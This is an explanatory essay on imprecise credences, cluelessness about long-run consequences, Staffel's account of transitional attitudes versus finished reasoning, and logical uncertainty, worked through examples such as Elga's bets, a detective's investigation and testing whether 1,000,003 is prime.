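Mahtani explains two such rules, the permissive rule and maximin, using a bet that costs $5 and returns $10 if it rains tomorrow, for someone whose credences in rain run from 0.4 to 0.8. The bet has an expected loss of $1 at a credence of 0.4 (0.4 × $10 − $5) and an expected gain of $3 at 0.8. The table also applies a rule from Ellsberg to the same bet.

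| Rule | How it works | The rain bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | Any action is allowed if at least one member recommends it | Accept or refuse |
| Maximin | Choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest | Refuse, since 0 is better than −$1 |
| Ellsberg's rule | Mix a best estimate with the lowest expected value | Depends on confidence in the estimate |

Under Ellsberg's rule, a person who has settled on a probability estimate gives a bet's expected value under that estimate a weight x, according to how much they trust the estimate, and gives the bet's lowest expected value the remaining weight, 1 − x. If the estimate for rain is 0.6, the bet has an expected value of $1 under that estimate and a lowest expected value of −$1. Its score is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, so the person should accept if x is above one half.

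Maximin also explains why the trader would buy the cryonics claim at 8 and sell it at 44. If a ticket pays 100 when a claim is true, someone following maximin will buy it for at most 100 times the lower probability and sell it for no less than 100 times the upper probability. The trader's prices therefore fit credences from 0.08 to 0.44. But the precise view can explain the same prices, so they don't show which account is right.

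Each rule has a drawback. Under maximin, you judge a bet by only the most pessimistic credence in the set, so you would refuse the rain bet even if the credences ran from 0.4 to 1. The permissive rule avoids this but often doesn't settle what to do. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls that paralysis, while defenders reply that it correctly describes a person whose evidence doesn't favour either option. If you have to choose anyway, the permissive rule allows either option but gives you no grounds for thinking that you picked the better one.

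### Evidence that widens the range

White raised a puzzle about learning in which you know nothing about a claim, P, so your credence in it is [0, 1]. A friend who knows whether P is true paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes "P" on one side and "not P" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You watch the coin land with "P" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

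Before the toss, every member of your committee had a credence of 0.5 in heads. Now that "P" has landed face up, you know that the coin landed heads if and only if P is true. If a member has a credence of q in P, the probability they gave to P being true and the coin landing heads was 0.5q, and the probability they gave to P being false and the coin landing tails was 0.5(1 − q). "P" lands face up in both cases, so its total probability was 0.5, and the member's credence in heads becomes 0.5q/0.5 = q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads spreads from {0.5} to [0, 1]. The same happens if "not P" lands face up. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

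White found this absurd, because you seem to learn nothing from the writing about how the coin landed. It is also odd to start with a credence of 0.5 if you know it will become [0, 1] whichever side you see.

Defenders answer that the writing is evidence about how the coin landed. If P were "you have won the lottery", you would be almost sure that your friend had written "not P" on the heads side, so seeing "P" would make you almost sure of tails. The writing is irrelevant only for a member whose credence in P is exactly 0.5. If you know nothing about P, you don't know whether the writing favors heads or tails, or how strongly. They add that your credence in heads given that "P" lands face up was already imprecise before the toss.

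This reply explains the widening but doesn't remove the practical problem it causes. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the coin landed heads. Before you look, the ticket is worth $5, and you should buy it. After you look, it is worth anywhere from $0 to $10, and under maximin you should refuse it. You know in advance that you will refuse whichever side you see, so it would be worth paying up to $1 not to look. For someone with exact credences, free information never has a negative expected value.

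### Credences that never move

A different problem is that evidence may not narrow your range of credences if you start from complete ignorance. Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and your credence that it favours heads is the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1. One toss lands heads. This multiplies the odds for each probability in the set by nine, so 0.5 moves to 0.9 and 0.1 moves to 0.5. But about 0.01 moves to 0.1, lower starting values fill in the range below that, and 0 and 1 don't move. The range is therefore still [0, 1], as it would be even after 24 heads in a row.

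Walley accepted this result because someone who starts with no opinion has nothing to learn from. He recommended credal sets that span almost all of the range from 0 to 1. If your credences run from 0.01 to 0.99, three heads in a row raise the bottom of the range to 0.88. The philosopher Susanna Rinard draws the stronger conclusion that [0, 1] is never a legitimate state of belief.

Trimming the range works, but someone has to choose how much to trim. If the range had started at 0.001 instead of 0.01, three heads would have raised the bottom only to 0.42. The precise view has much the same problem with ignorance priors, where reasonable starting points lead to the most different estimates when there is least evidence. More tosses make the choice matter less under both views.

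### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against the imprecise view concerns two bets that someone offers you one after the other. You know from the start that both are coming, and you may take either, both or neither. Here they are as bets on the stranger's bag:

| Next object | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toothpaste | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Win $5 |
| Anything else | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Win $5 |

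Refusing both bets gives up a certain $5. Anyone with an exact credence will accept at least one, because bet A has a positive expected value if their credence in toothpaste is below 0.6, and bet B does if it is above 0.4. But if your credences range from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. When the bets are considered separately, the permissive rule allows you to refuse each one, and maximin requires it. Elga concluded that perfectly rational people always have exact credences, because he thought that no plausible rule for credal sets would forbid refusing both bets.

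Chandler replied to this argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich defended maximin against it in *Unsharp sharpness*. Their defence works if you think ahead. Once you hold bet A, adding bet B turns a possible loss into a certain $5, so maximin requires you to take it. If you refuse bet A, maximin requires you to refuse bet B as well, which leaves you with nothing. You can foresee this at the start, so you should take both bets. Elga later acknowledged that some rules for credal sets forbid refusing both.

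The permissive rule can also meet the challenge if you apply it to whole plans. Every committee member would take at least one of the bets, so no member recommends a plan to refuse both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject more of Elga's argument. They think that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that a rational person may sometimes refuse both bets.

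Elga's argument therefore doesn't establish the precise view, though it shows that people with credal sets have to plan. If bet B came as a surprise, someone who had already refused bet A could refuse B too and end up with nothing, but they would never have known that a guaranteed $5 was on offer.

### Accuracy and arbitrary edges

A proper scoring rule gives someone with a credence of 0.7 a reason to report 0.7. No strictly proper rule that scores with a single number can do the same for all credal sets. For example, suppose we give a credence of [0, 1] the same penalty whether the claim turns out true or false, which seems fair because it favours neither. Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the penalty for [0, 1] is higher, anyone who holds it and cares about accuracy should switch to 0.5. If it is lower, anyone at 0.5 who cares about accuracy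 should switch to [0, 1], even for a coin they know to be fair. If it is exactly 0.25, accuracy gives them no reason to prefer either credence.

This result is awkward for Joyce, who believes both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they should sometimes be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he can't hold both views. One response is to score a credal set with a set of numbers, one for each member, but Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, show that this can allow someone to raise her credence without new evidence. In their example, Delia has a credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets but would enjoy believing in it. On one natural way of comparing such scores, [0, 1] is no less accurate than 0.1, so she moves to [0, 1]. Then 0.9 is no less accurate than [0, 1],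 so she moves to 0.9.

Builes and colleagues propose judging credences by the guesses they allow. With a credence of 0.1, Delia may guess only that there is no such life. If she moves to [0, 1], she may guess either way, including a guess she currently thinks is probably wrong. Accuracy therefore gives her a reason not to move. Someone who starts at [0, 1] can already guess either way, so they lose nothing by settling on a number. If this is right, a person with no exact credence about the stranger's bag may adopt one, even though the evidence doesn't require it.

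If we can ask why a credence should be 0.75 and not 0.75001, we can also ask why a credal set should stop at 0.4 and not 0.41. Replacing the credal set with a set of credal sets raises the same question about the new set's boundaries. Weighting the members of the original set doesn't help either, because averaging them by those weights produces an exact credence again. Williamson concludes that we should stop at exact credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the practical answer that credal sets are a model of belief, and a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. That answer is reasonable if the set describes human beliefs, but less satisfying if the set is supposed to be what the evidence requires.

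Another answer is that the word "credence" is vague. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani compares a credence to a resting heart rate. There are many ways of resting, each with a slightly different pulse, so nobody clearly has a resting heart rate of exactly 75.047, though a person's rate is clearly above 20 and below 200. Similarly, no exact number is clearly someone's credence that a neighbour has a tin of sardines, but the credence is clearly above some numbers and below others. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that treating imprecise credences as vague also avoids the problem raised by Elga's bets. On this approach, the edges of the range can be vague too. However, it makes imprecision partly a matter of how we use a word, whereas Levi and Joyce thought it was a proper response to poor evidence.

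### Long-run effects

The disagreement matters most to people who want to judge actions by all their consequences, however distant. In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about these consequences. Helping a stranger across the road might delay a passing driver, change which children the driver has, and lead to the birth of a tyrant. But not helping might do the same, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to, so it seems reasonable to let the two possibilities cancel out. Giving to a charity that prevents malaria is harder to assess. It may affect population size and economic growth for generations, and there are serious arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad. The arguments differ in kind, so there is no obvious reason to think they balance. Greaves suggested that a credal set might describe this state of mind.

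If some members of the committee expect the donation to do good overall and others expect harm, the permissive rule allows the donor to give or to keep the money. A small improvement, such as slightly cheaper mosquito nets, leaves both options permissible.

Anthony DiGiovanni has extended this argument in a series of essays about unawareness, meaning that many consequences of our actions have not occurred to us. He addresses impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good and count everyone equally, wherever and whenever they live. He argues that their understanding of the long run is too coarse to give them a reason to prefer any action over any other. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for responses, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional one.

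One entrant defended acting on a best guess, as if one had exact probabilities, even without stating them. DiGiovanni had argued that people can safely ignore unknown dangers in a sandwich because they understand how food works and have eaten many sandwiches. The entrant replied that unknown dangers are by definition ones people don't understand, and that nobody has eaten this particular sandwich. If unawareness doesn't stop us from having lunch, the entrant argued, it shouldn't stop us from giving to charity. DiGiovanni answers that unawareness matters only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the gaps. This seems right, because a credal set causes no trouble when every member recommends the same action. The entrant objects that nobody has checked whether the decision to eat a sandwich depends on such choices.

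The entrant also argued that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. People also learned from evidence before anyone published Bayes' theorem in 1763, and the entrant expects that someone may eventually find a formal theory of reasoning under unawareness. But mathematicians have found out whether many of their earlier hunches were correct. No one has had such feedback about effects a thousand years away, so the analogy gives little reason to trust hunches about them.

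The same difficulty affects the entrant's claim that forecasting lies on a continuum, from dice through world politics to the distant future, with no point at which estimates become worthless. DiGiovanni doubts that success in political forecasting is much evidence about the far future. The entrant responds that the same doubt would apply to using forecasts up to 2025 to judge forecasts for 2027. But accuracy a few months ahead is much better evidence about next year than about the next millennium, even though a continuum makes it hard to say where estimates stop being useful.

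The last defence is that unknown effects cancel out on average. DiGiovanni had rejected this using an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. He argued that if you have no idea whether a pause would do more good than harm, a rise from 34,000 signatures to 40,000 shouldn't lead you to favour one. The entrant offered a different case, in which Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks which weighs more. With no evidence favouring either, the entrant would expect the scales to balance on average. Alice then takes a pebble from the left pile. The entrant took this as slight evidence that the left pile was still heavier, because an object picked at random is more likely to come from the bigger pile.

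A commenter called this defence the crux of the essay but objected to the pebble, because the way Alice picked it is better evidence than anything the entrant had before. A fairer test would be a breeze blowing a little dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who then bets on the dustier pile is assuming that all their earlier evidence balanced exactly. The objection is good. Assuming a balance does little harm when the earlier evidence is only that Alice is right-handed and that English speakers read from left to right, but when the evidence consists of long arguments about population and growth, whether it balances is what is in dispute.

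The entrant preferred exact probabilities to imprecise ones. DiGiovanni had described someone who can't say whether a pause is more likely to help or to backfire, yet doesn't find the two cases equally plausible. The entrant could not imagine being in that position. DiGiovanni, one of the judges, replied that this missed the intuition behind the example, that a definite answer seems arbitrary. In July 2026 another reader shared Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on the Effective Altruism Forum and took its argument as a reason not to worry about unawareness. That reason looks weak given the replies to Elga. DiGiovanni's own summary, *Cluelessness*, identifies a more promising target, his claim that someone without exact expected values should sometimes do without a best guess too. Keynes had already allowed that we can sometimes tell which of two probabilities is greater without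 being able to measure either.

### What an ideal thinker would have

The entrant admitted to going back and forth on questions such as the pause, but put this down to unfinished thinking. Each new thought moved the entrant's credence further than 6,000 signatures would. On this account, there is an exact credence, and the entrant could find it, or at least approach it, by thinking for longer.

Both sides agree that no human has exact credences about everything. Defenders of the precise view explain this by human limits. Defenders of the imprecise view think that even someone with unlimited computing power and perfect self-knowledge could lack an exact credence if the evidence were poor enough.

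Unlimited computing power would let a thinker immediately work out everything that follows from its evidence and starting probabilities, including whether 8,051 is prime. It would help with the stranger's bag only if the thinker already had starting probabilities for what strangers carry around with jellyfish, and calculation alone doesn't supply those. A defender of the precise view can look for a rule that picks out the right starting probabilities, but then faces the problem of the 60-mile trip, where spreading probability evenly over time and over speed gave different answers. Or the defender can allow ideal thinkers to start from different probabilities. Each would then have an exact credence in toothpaste, but the evidence would not make any one of those credences the best estimate.

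## How does honest uncertainty differ from unfinished reasoning?

The entrant who kept wavering about an AI pause attributed this to unfinished thinking, and may have been right. But someone whose evidence supports no single credence could waver in the same way however long they thought. Unfinished reasoning and honest uncertainty can feel very similar.

In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, the philosopher Julia Staffel separates honest uncertainty from unfinished reasoning by dividing inquiry into collecting evidence and working out what it shows. A transitional attitude is a credence or neutral state that someone has while still working this out. A terminal attitude is the credence, belief or neutral state they reach when they finish. It can still be uncertain or temporary, because someone can finish examining their evidence, conclude that it leaves the question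 open, and go looking for more.

Her main example is a murder. Manny is the killer and has planted evidence to incriminate Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. She then goes through it more carefully and finds details that don't fit together. Her confidence in Fred's guilt drops to 2%, and she believes he is innocent, even though she has learned nothing new about the crime.

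In another version of the story, the odd details leave her 50% confident that someone framed Fred. She has done all she can with her evidence, but she now knows what she overlooked at the murder scene, so she goes back, finds it and clears Fred.

Staffel's other example is Una, a beginner taking a logic test. She has to say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true no matter which of its parts are true, like "it is raining or it isn't". After first reading the formula, she is 50% confident that it is a tautology. She then writes out a truth table, which checks every combination of true and false, and her confidence rises to 80%. She isn't sure she filled in the table correctly, so she plans to check the result with a step-by-step proof. In one version of the example, she completes the proof and becomes virtually certain. In the other, she runs out of time and writes "tautology"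 based on her 80% confidence.

| Stage | Credence | What she has done so far | Kind of attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fletcher, first look | 90% that Fred did it | Glanced over all the evidence | Transitional |
| Fletcher, inconclusive version | 50% that someone framed Fred | Examined all the evidence she has | Terminal |
| Una, first reading | 50% that it is a tautology | Read the formula | Transitional |
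| Una, after the truth table | 80% | Used one method out of two | Transitional |
| Una, after the proof | Nearly 100% | Used both methods | Terminal |

### Two ways of being at 50%

If Fletcher and Una each had to bet while they were at 50%, they should accept the same odds. But Fletcher's evidence supports 50%, while Una is there only because she hasn't finished reasoning. Fletcher could keep rereading her notes and still be at 50%. Una already knows the rules that make the formula a tautology, so her evidence isn't evenly balanced, and she can move off 50% by working through the formula on paper, without any new facts.

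A credence that an untossed coin will land heads is easy to shift, but only by tossing the coin, whereas Una's credence can change a lot with no new evidence.

A finished conclusion can also become unfinished again. Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* describes Claire and Mallory, who agree to split a lunch bill with a 20% tip. Claire calculates that they owe $25 each, and Mallory gets $27. Claire is right, but neither of them knows that. Suppose both now have 50% credence in each answer. They know that the bill fully supports one answer, not 50% credence in each, so they will do the sum again.

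Philosophers disagree about what Claire should think in the meantime. Some say she should stick to $25 because she calculated correctly, but this is poor guidance when she can't tell whether she did. Others say she should lower her confidence, even though the bill still entails $25. Staffel argues that $25 remains the only conclusion the bill supports, and that lower confidence is reasonable as a placeholder until Claire has checked.

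Whether an attitude is terminal depends on what the person set out to do. A student less careful than Una might stop after the truth table, and 80% would then be her conclusion. Staffel accepts this, and also that the line between the two kinds of attitude is probably blurred. A terminal attitude is therefore not always better supported than an unfinished one, since the careless student's 80% has no more support than Una's.

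People can also finish reasoning about one part of a question before they settle the rest. Fletcher finds Camel cigarette butts at the murder scene, and Fred smokes Camels. But the butts have filters, and she has only ever seen him smoke unfiltered Camels. Her high confidence that he didn't drop them is terminal, although she is still deliberating about who the murderer is.

### Why "I can't tell yet" can be the right answer

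A conclusion usually stays put until new evidence arrives or the person suspects a mistake, whereas a transitional credence changes as the person keeps thinking. People also use conclusions to revise their other beliefs. Once Fletcher has concluded that Fred is innocent, she can rethink what she believes about Manny. Earlier, when she was 90% confident of Fred's guilt, it would have been wasteful to start distrusting everyone who had vouched for him, because she would have had to undo it all an hour later.

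Honest uncertainty and unfinished reasoning also differ in what people are willing to say. If a colleague asks Fletcher after her first look who did it, "Fred, 90%" would truthfully report her credence, but the colleague would probably take it as the result of her examination, which she has barely begun. Staffel observes that people in this position often prefer to say "I can't tell yet", or to warn that it looks like Fred but they still need to think about it.

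If Fletcher says only "I can't tell yet," she withholds an estimate she has. That answer is still honest if her colleague wants to know what the evidence shows, because Fletcher hasn't worked that out. If the colleague must decide tonight whether to let Fred go, the number with a warning is more useful.

There is also a theoretical reason to wait. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that people can expect to make better decisions if they use all the available evidence, provided that obtaining and processing it takes no time or other resources. Staffel takes this to support basing decisions on terminal attitudes where possible. Good's condition often isn't met, because thinking takes time; Una has to write something before the test ends. Acting on a transitional credence can also be sensible when the action would do little harm either way. For example, Fletcher can keep Fred from destroying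 evidence, because this precaution would do little harm if Fred turned out to be innocent.

These differences are typical but have exceptions. For example, a transitional credence near the end of long, careful thought may deserve more trust than a hasty conclusion.

### Reasonable credences that the evidence doesn't support

Fletcher's evidence never supported 90% confidence in Fred's guilt, because it pointed to his innocence all along, though she had not yet seen how. This creates a difficulty for standard theories of justification, which distinguish propositional justification (what a person's evidence justifies, whether or not they have noticed) from doxastic justification (what they believe *because* of that evidence). On most accounts an attitude can't have doxastic justification without propositional justification, so Fletcher's 90% confidence has neither.

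Bayesian theories, which apply the rules of probability to credences, have the same difficulty with Una. They require a credence of 1 in every tautology, so she breaks their rules whether her credence is 50% or 80%.

Yet it would have been strange for Fletcher to think Fred innocent before she had noticed anything wrong. Staffel imagines a version of Fletcher who does so because she always infers the opposite of what her evidence seems to show. When the evidence seems to implicate Fred, she goes straight to 2%. Her evidence does support that credence, but her method would fail in most other cases. So while someone is still thinking, the credence closest to the right final answer may not be the most reasonable one to have.

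Staffel therefore proposes a separate standard for transitional attitudes, which she calls *pro tem* rationality (rationality for the time being). The person must be using a permissible method for settling the question, which excludes astrology, for example. Their credence must also fit the evidence they have considered so far and how thoroughly they have considered it, and they must hold it because it fits. Fletcher's 90% credence can meet this standard after a first look at the evidence, but it would not if it came from always inferring the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

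The standard is only a schema, as Staffel acknowledges, and it doesn't specify how confident someone should be after a first look at the evidence. Another detective who knew how often killers plant evidence might have been only 70% confident. We would have to define "permissible" and "suit" before we could use the standard to judge whether that detective or Fletcher had responded better.

### Suspending judgment while still inquiring

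Jane Friedman originally denied that someone who is still deliberating has suspended judgment. In her later papers, as Staffel summarises them, she treats suspension as the central *inquiring attitude*, and thinks that wondering or being curious about a question involves suspending judgment on it. She thinks belief settles a question, so she considers it incoherent to believe that Fred is innocent while still inquiring into whether he is.

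On this view, Fletcher at 50% is suspending judgment, and so is Una at both 50% and 80%. The description is fair, but it leaves out Una's progress and the fact that Fletcher needs to visit the murder scene while Una needs to sit and think.

Other philosophers doubt that suspending judgment is a distinct attitude. Brössel and Eder, in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, point out that belief and desire are independent, so people can believe it will rain whether or not they want it to. But nobody can coherently believe that it will rain while suspending judgment about whether it will. If suspending judgment were as basic an attitude as desiring, this conflict would need explaining. They take the conflict as a reason to look for an account of suspension in terms of beliefs and credences, but not as proof that there must be one.

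We can't define suspended judgment as a middling credence alone. Brössel and Eder use del Rio's example of an urn that contains only red and blue marbles, in unknown proportions, from which someone will draw in an unknown way. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment both on whether the first marble drawn will be blue and on whether all the marbles drawn will be. But if each of ten draws has an independent probability of 0.5 of being blue, the probability that all ten are blue is about 0.1%. Assuming independence makes this figure too low, since a run of blue marbles would be evidence that the urn is mostly blue. If we instead start by treating every proportion as equally likely, and assume each marble is put back after its draw, the probability is 1/11, or about 9%. That is still low, and it falls further with more draws.

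Brössel and Eder conclude that suspending judgment also depends on how people regard their own credences. The philosopher Thomas Raleigh had earlier made a similar proposal, that suspending involves believing that one "cannot yet tell" on one's evidence. Fletcher could naturally believe this both when she has just started and when she has finished and found the evidence inconclusive. Accounts like this still need to distinguish waiting for evidence from needing to think.

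### The gardener

McGrath comes closer to separating honest uncertainty from unfinished reasoning when he distinguishes agnosticism from putting off judgment. He counts someone as agnostic if their confidence is too low for belief and too high for disbelief, and holds that only their evidence and their appreciation of it can justify being agnostic.

In *Suspension in Inquiry*, Staffel tests this on another of Fletcher's cases. Fletcher knows many facts about a murder but hasn't solved it, and a DNA result due tomorrow will probably settle it. Her present evidence is inconclusive, so she is in much the same position as the patient waiting for a skin test. McGrath's division works well for both cases.

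Staffel then changes the case slightly. The evidence Fletcher already has points to the gardener, and she would see this if she thought for another couple of hours. She doesn't know that, and reasonably decides to go home and wait for the DNA. (Some people have told Staffel that they blame Fletcher for not thinking more today, but Staffel asks us to assume that she isn't being lazy.)

Fletcher still seems right to be undecided about the gardener tonight, and McGrath's division can't explain why. Putting off judgment is easy to justify, but only evidence can justify her middling confidence, and her evidence supports high confidence that the gardener did it. The coming DNA result doesn't justify her indecision either, because even if no result were coming, she would seem right to be undecided until she had made the connection.

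McGrath could reply that Fletcher's neutrality is justified because she doesn't yet appreciate what her evidence shows. Staffel answers with the example of Detective Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion and overlooks evidence he already has that undermines it. If failing to appreciate evidence could justify Fletcher's neutrality, it could also justify Tupper's belief.

On her own account, they differ because Tupper has reached a conclusion and Fletcher hasn't. A conclusion has to fit all of a person's evidence, while a transitional attitude only has to fit the stage of reasoning they have reached. Tupper might have escaped criticism by calling his idea a first impression, but that seems acceptable if he then checked it before relying on it.

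### Does thinking produce new evidence?

One could avoid having two standards by arguing that working something out gives Fletcher new evidence. In the gardener case, her evidence would then support being undecided tonight and would support the gardener's guilt only after she had made the connection. The ordinary standard would fit both stages.

Reasoning does seem to produce new evidence in some cases. A completed truth table is something new on the page, and Una can treat it as evidence much as she would a note from her teacher. Staffel allows that reasoning may sometimes produce evidence, but she objects to the claim that it always does, because that removes the distinction between having evidence and recognising what it shows. Fletcher might naturally say of Fred, "I thought the evidence incriminated him, but then I realised that it didn't." If reasoning always produced new evidence,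 she would be mistaken, because her original evidence really did incriminate him.

A defender can answer that people speak loosely. Staffel's later argument is harder to avoid. It starts from three claims:

- What Fletcher may justifiably believe depends on all her evidence.
- To be justified in believing that the gardener did it, she must see that her evidence supports this.
- Once she sees this, her insight becomes part of her evidence.

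Fletcher sees that her original evidence, E, supports the gardener's guilt. This insight joins E to make a larger body of evidence, E*. By the first two claims, she must now see that E* supports the gardener's guilt. That insight enlarges her evidence again, and she must assess the new total too. Because this process never ends, she could never be justified in believing anything.

Dropping any of the three claims stops the regress, but then the view can't explain the gardener case. If justification doesn't depend on all the gardener's evidence, her new insight needn't change what she may believe. If she can be justified without seeing the connection, the fact that she hasn't seen it doesn't explain why she should be undecided tonight. And if insights aren't evidence, we have to give up the idea that thinking produces evidence.

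Other philosophers have tried to stop the regress by dropping the last claim, and Staffel considers whether their views could make her second standard unnecessary. Matt Lutz thinks people need only suitable background beliefs about what explains what. But Fletcher's background beliefs presumably stay the same all evening, so they can't explain why she should be undecided at one point and confident later. Brian Weatherson holds that obvious inferences need no extra support, while less obvious ones may require a person to work out some intermediate step first. This view fits Una's proof well, but it fits the gardener case only if Fletcher is missing a step.

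She may not be. For example, she might know from one statement that the killer used the side gate, and from another, forty pages later, that only the gardener had a key to it, but not have thought of the two facts together. Once she does, the inference is trivial. A defender could say that noticing them together gives her new evidence, but that brings back the claim that started the regress. Staffel's two standards handle this case better, though Staffel presents her view only as the best so far.

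### Believing before the thinking is over

Staffel originally held that credences and suspended judgments could be transitional, but beliefs could not. She followed Friedman's view that believing an answer settles the question, so someone who believes a formula is a tautology has stopped deliberating about whether it is one.

She has since reconsidered. In her 2025 paper, *Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?*, she asks whether it is ever rational to believe an answer to a question before one has finished deliberating. Her tentative answer, given in the title, is yes. The abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, distinguishes this from the more familiar question of whether someone who has already settled on an answer may keep inquiring.

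Ordinary speech supports her view. After the truth table, Una could say "I think it's a tautology, but let me finish the proof" without seeming to contradict herself. A defender of the older view could reply that Una doesn't believe it yet. The philosopher Michele Palmira describes an attitude he calls hypothesis, in which a person leans towards one answer and concentrates on confirming or refuting it, but isn't ready to rely on it elsewhere. That would explain why Una goes on to look for a proof. The explanation is less convincing if, when pressed for time, she would tell a friend the answer and move on to the next question.

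If beliefs can be transitional, "I think so" is as ambiguous as "50%", because either could be someone's conclusion or just where their reasoning stands so far. Staffel also published a book on reasoning in progress, *Unfinished Business*, in 2025.

### Has one finished?

A person can ask whether more thought, without new evidence, would probably move their estimate. Una at 80% should answer yes. If she expects the proof to settle the matter, she has an 80% chance of going up by 20 points and a 20% chance of going down by 80, so the average size of the move is 32 points:

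0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32

The possible increases and decreases balance, so her expected final credence is still 80%. If she expected the proof to raise her credence on average, she should raise it now. Someone can therefore know that an estimate will change without knowing whether it will rise or fall.

Under the Brier score, Una's expected penalty is 0.16 if she states 80% now and close to zero if she finishes the proof first. Fletcher's evidence is inconclusive. Her expected penalty at 50% is 0.25, and rereading her notes won't reduce it.

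It also helps to ask whether the person can name a step they haven't yet taken. Una can name the proof, and Claire can name the sum she needs to redo. If someone can't name a step, their estimate may still move, but perhaps only because they are reviewing the same considerations in a different mood. The entrant's credence about a pause moved with every new thought, which suggests unfinished reasoning. But unless the entrant could name a comparison or calculation that would settle it, more thought might only have kept it moving. In that case, a range would have described the entrant's position better than "not yet".

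People can report what they still have to do along with their estimate. Una can say "80%, but I haven't done the proof", and Fletcher can say "50%, and I need to go back to the scene".

Someone can ask both questions and still not notice that their reasoning is unfinished. On the night before the DNA result, Fletcher can't name the step that would lead her to the gardener, because to name it she would have to think of the two statements together. She may also expect to learn little from another hour with her notes. Her record is a better guide than her feeling that she has finished. If a second reading has changed her mind in a third of her past cases, she should expect about a one-in-three chance that it will do so again, even when she can't think of anything she has missed.

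## What should a reasoner report before it has worked out the answer?

Una can sensibly report 80% while her proof is unfinished, even though standard probability theory requires her to be certain of everything that logic and mathematics guarantee, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

Standard probability theory can't represent logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim that reasoning alone could settle. The theory requires that if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in standard logic a mathematical truth follows from anything. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of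 the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it a credence of 0. The rule allows no credence in between, even before the reasoner has worked out the digit.

Some philosophers accept this as a description of an ideal thinker. But the ideal doesn't help someone halfway through a calculation, who knows that the right credence is 0 or 1 but not which.

### Is 1,000,003 prime?

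Suppose someone asks you whether 1,000,003 is prime, and you have only pen and paper. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000,003, this is about one in 13.8. Before doing any division, you can treat the number like any other of its size and give a credence of about 0.072 that it is prime.

The number 1,000,003 is odd, so 2 doesn't divide it. Half of all numbers are even, and none of the primes near a million are, so ruling out 2 doubles the share that are prime. Ruling out 3 removes a third of the remaining numbers, which multiplies the share by 3/2, and ruling out 5 multiplies it by 5/4. Your credence is now 0.072 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 0.27. You can rule out 7, 11 and 13 together, because all three divide 999,999, so dividing 1,000,003 by any of them leaves a remainder of 4.

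| Primes you have just ruled out | Multiply by | Credence that 1,000,003 is prime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 0.072 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 3.75 | 0.27 |
| 7, 11 and 13 | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| The other 19 below 100 | 1.59 | 0.60 |
| The 143 from 101 to 997 | 1.49 | 0.89 |

Your credence has risen steeply, though nobody has told you anything about the number. You were right to hold each earlier figure when you did. About 38% of the numbers near a million with no prime factor up to 13 are prime, so someone who gave each of them a 38% chance of being prime would be well calibrated.

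No prime below 100 divides the nearby number 1,000,001 either, so after those checks you would give it 0.60 too. The next prime, 101, does divide it (101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001), so your credence would then drop to 0. Before that check, 0.60 was as reasonable for 1,000,001 as for 1,000,003.

The last row of the table is misleading, because by then you have the answer. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no bigger than its square root, which here is just over 1,000. You have tried all 168 primes up to 1,000 and none of them divides 1,000,003, so it is prime. This proof justifies a probability of 1, which further multiplying could not do. Multiplying gives only 0.89 because it treats divisibility by one prime as unrelated to divisibility by another. By that estimate, 8.1% of numbers near a million have no prime factor below 1,000. The true figure is 7.2%, because the only such numbers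 are the primes.

You might reasonably start well above 0.072, because people who ask whether a number is prime rarely pick it at random. The choice of prior matters less here than it did for the stranger's bag, because everyone who finishes the divisions reaches the same answer, whatever prior they started with.

### Losing to a bookmaker who has done the sums

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) opens with a similar difficulty. Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of π can fully comply with the standard theory only by computing the digit, even if that costs more than the prize is worth.

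Hacking's remedy begins with the Dutch book argument. Suppose that after ruling out 2, 3 and 5 you sell a ticket for 27 cents that pays $1 if 1,000,003 is prime. A bookmaker who has done all the divisions will buy it and make a certain profit of 73 cents. You would also lose if you sold a bet on a horse race to someone who had already seen the finish. In both cases you lose because the buyer knows something you don't, which doesn't show that your credences are inconsistent with each other.

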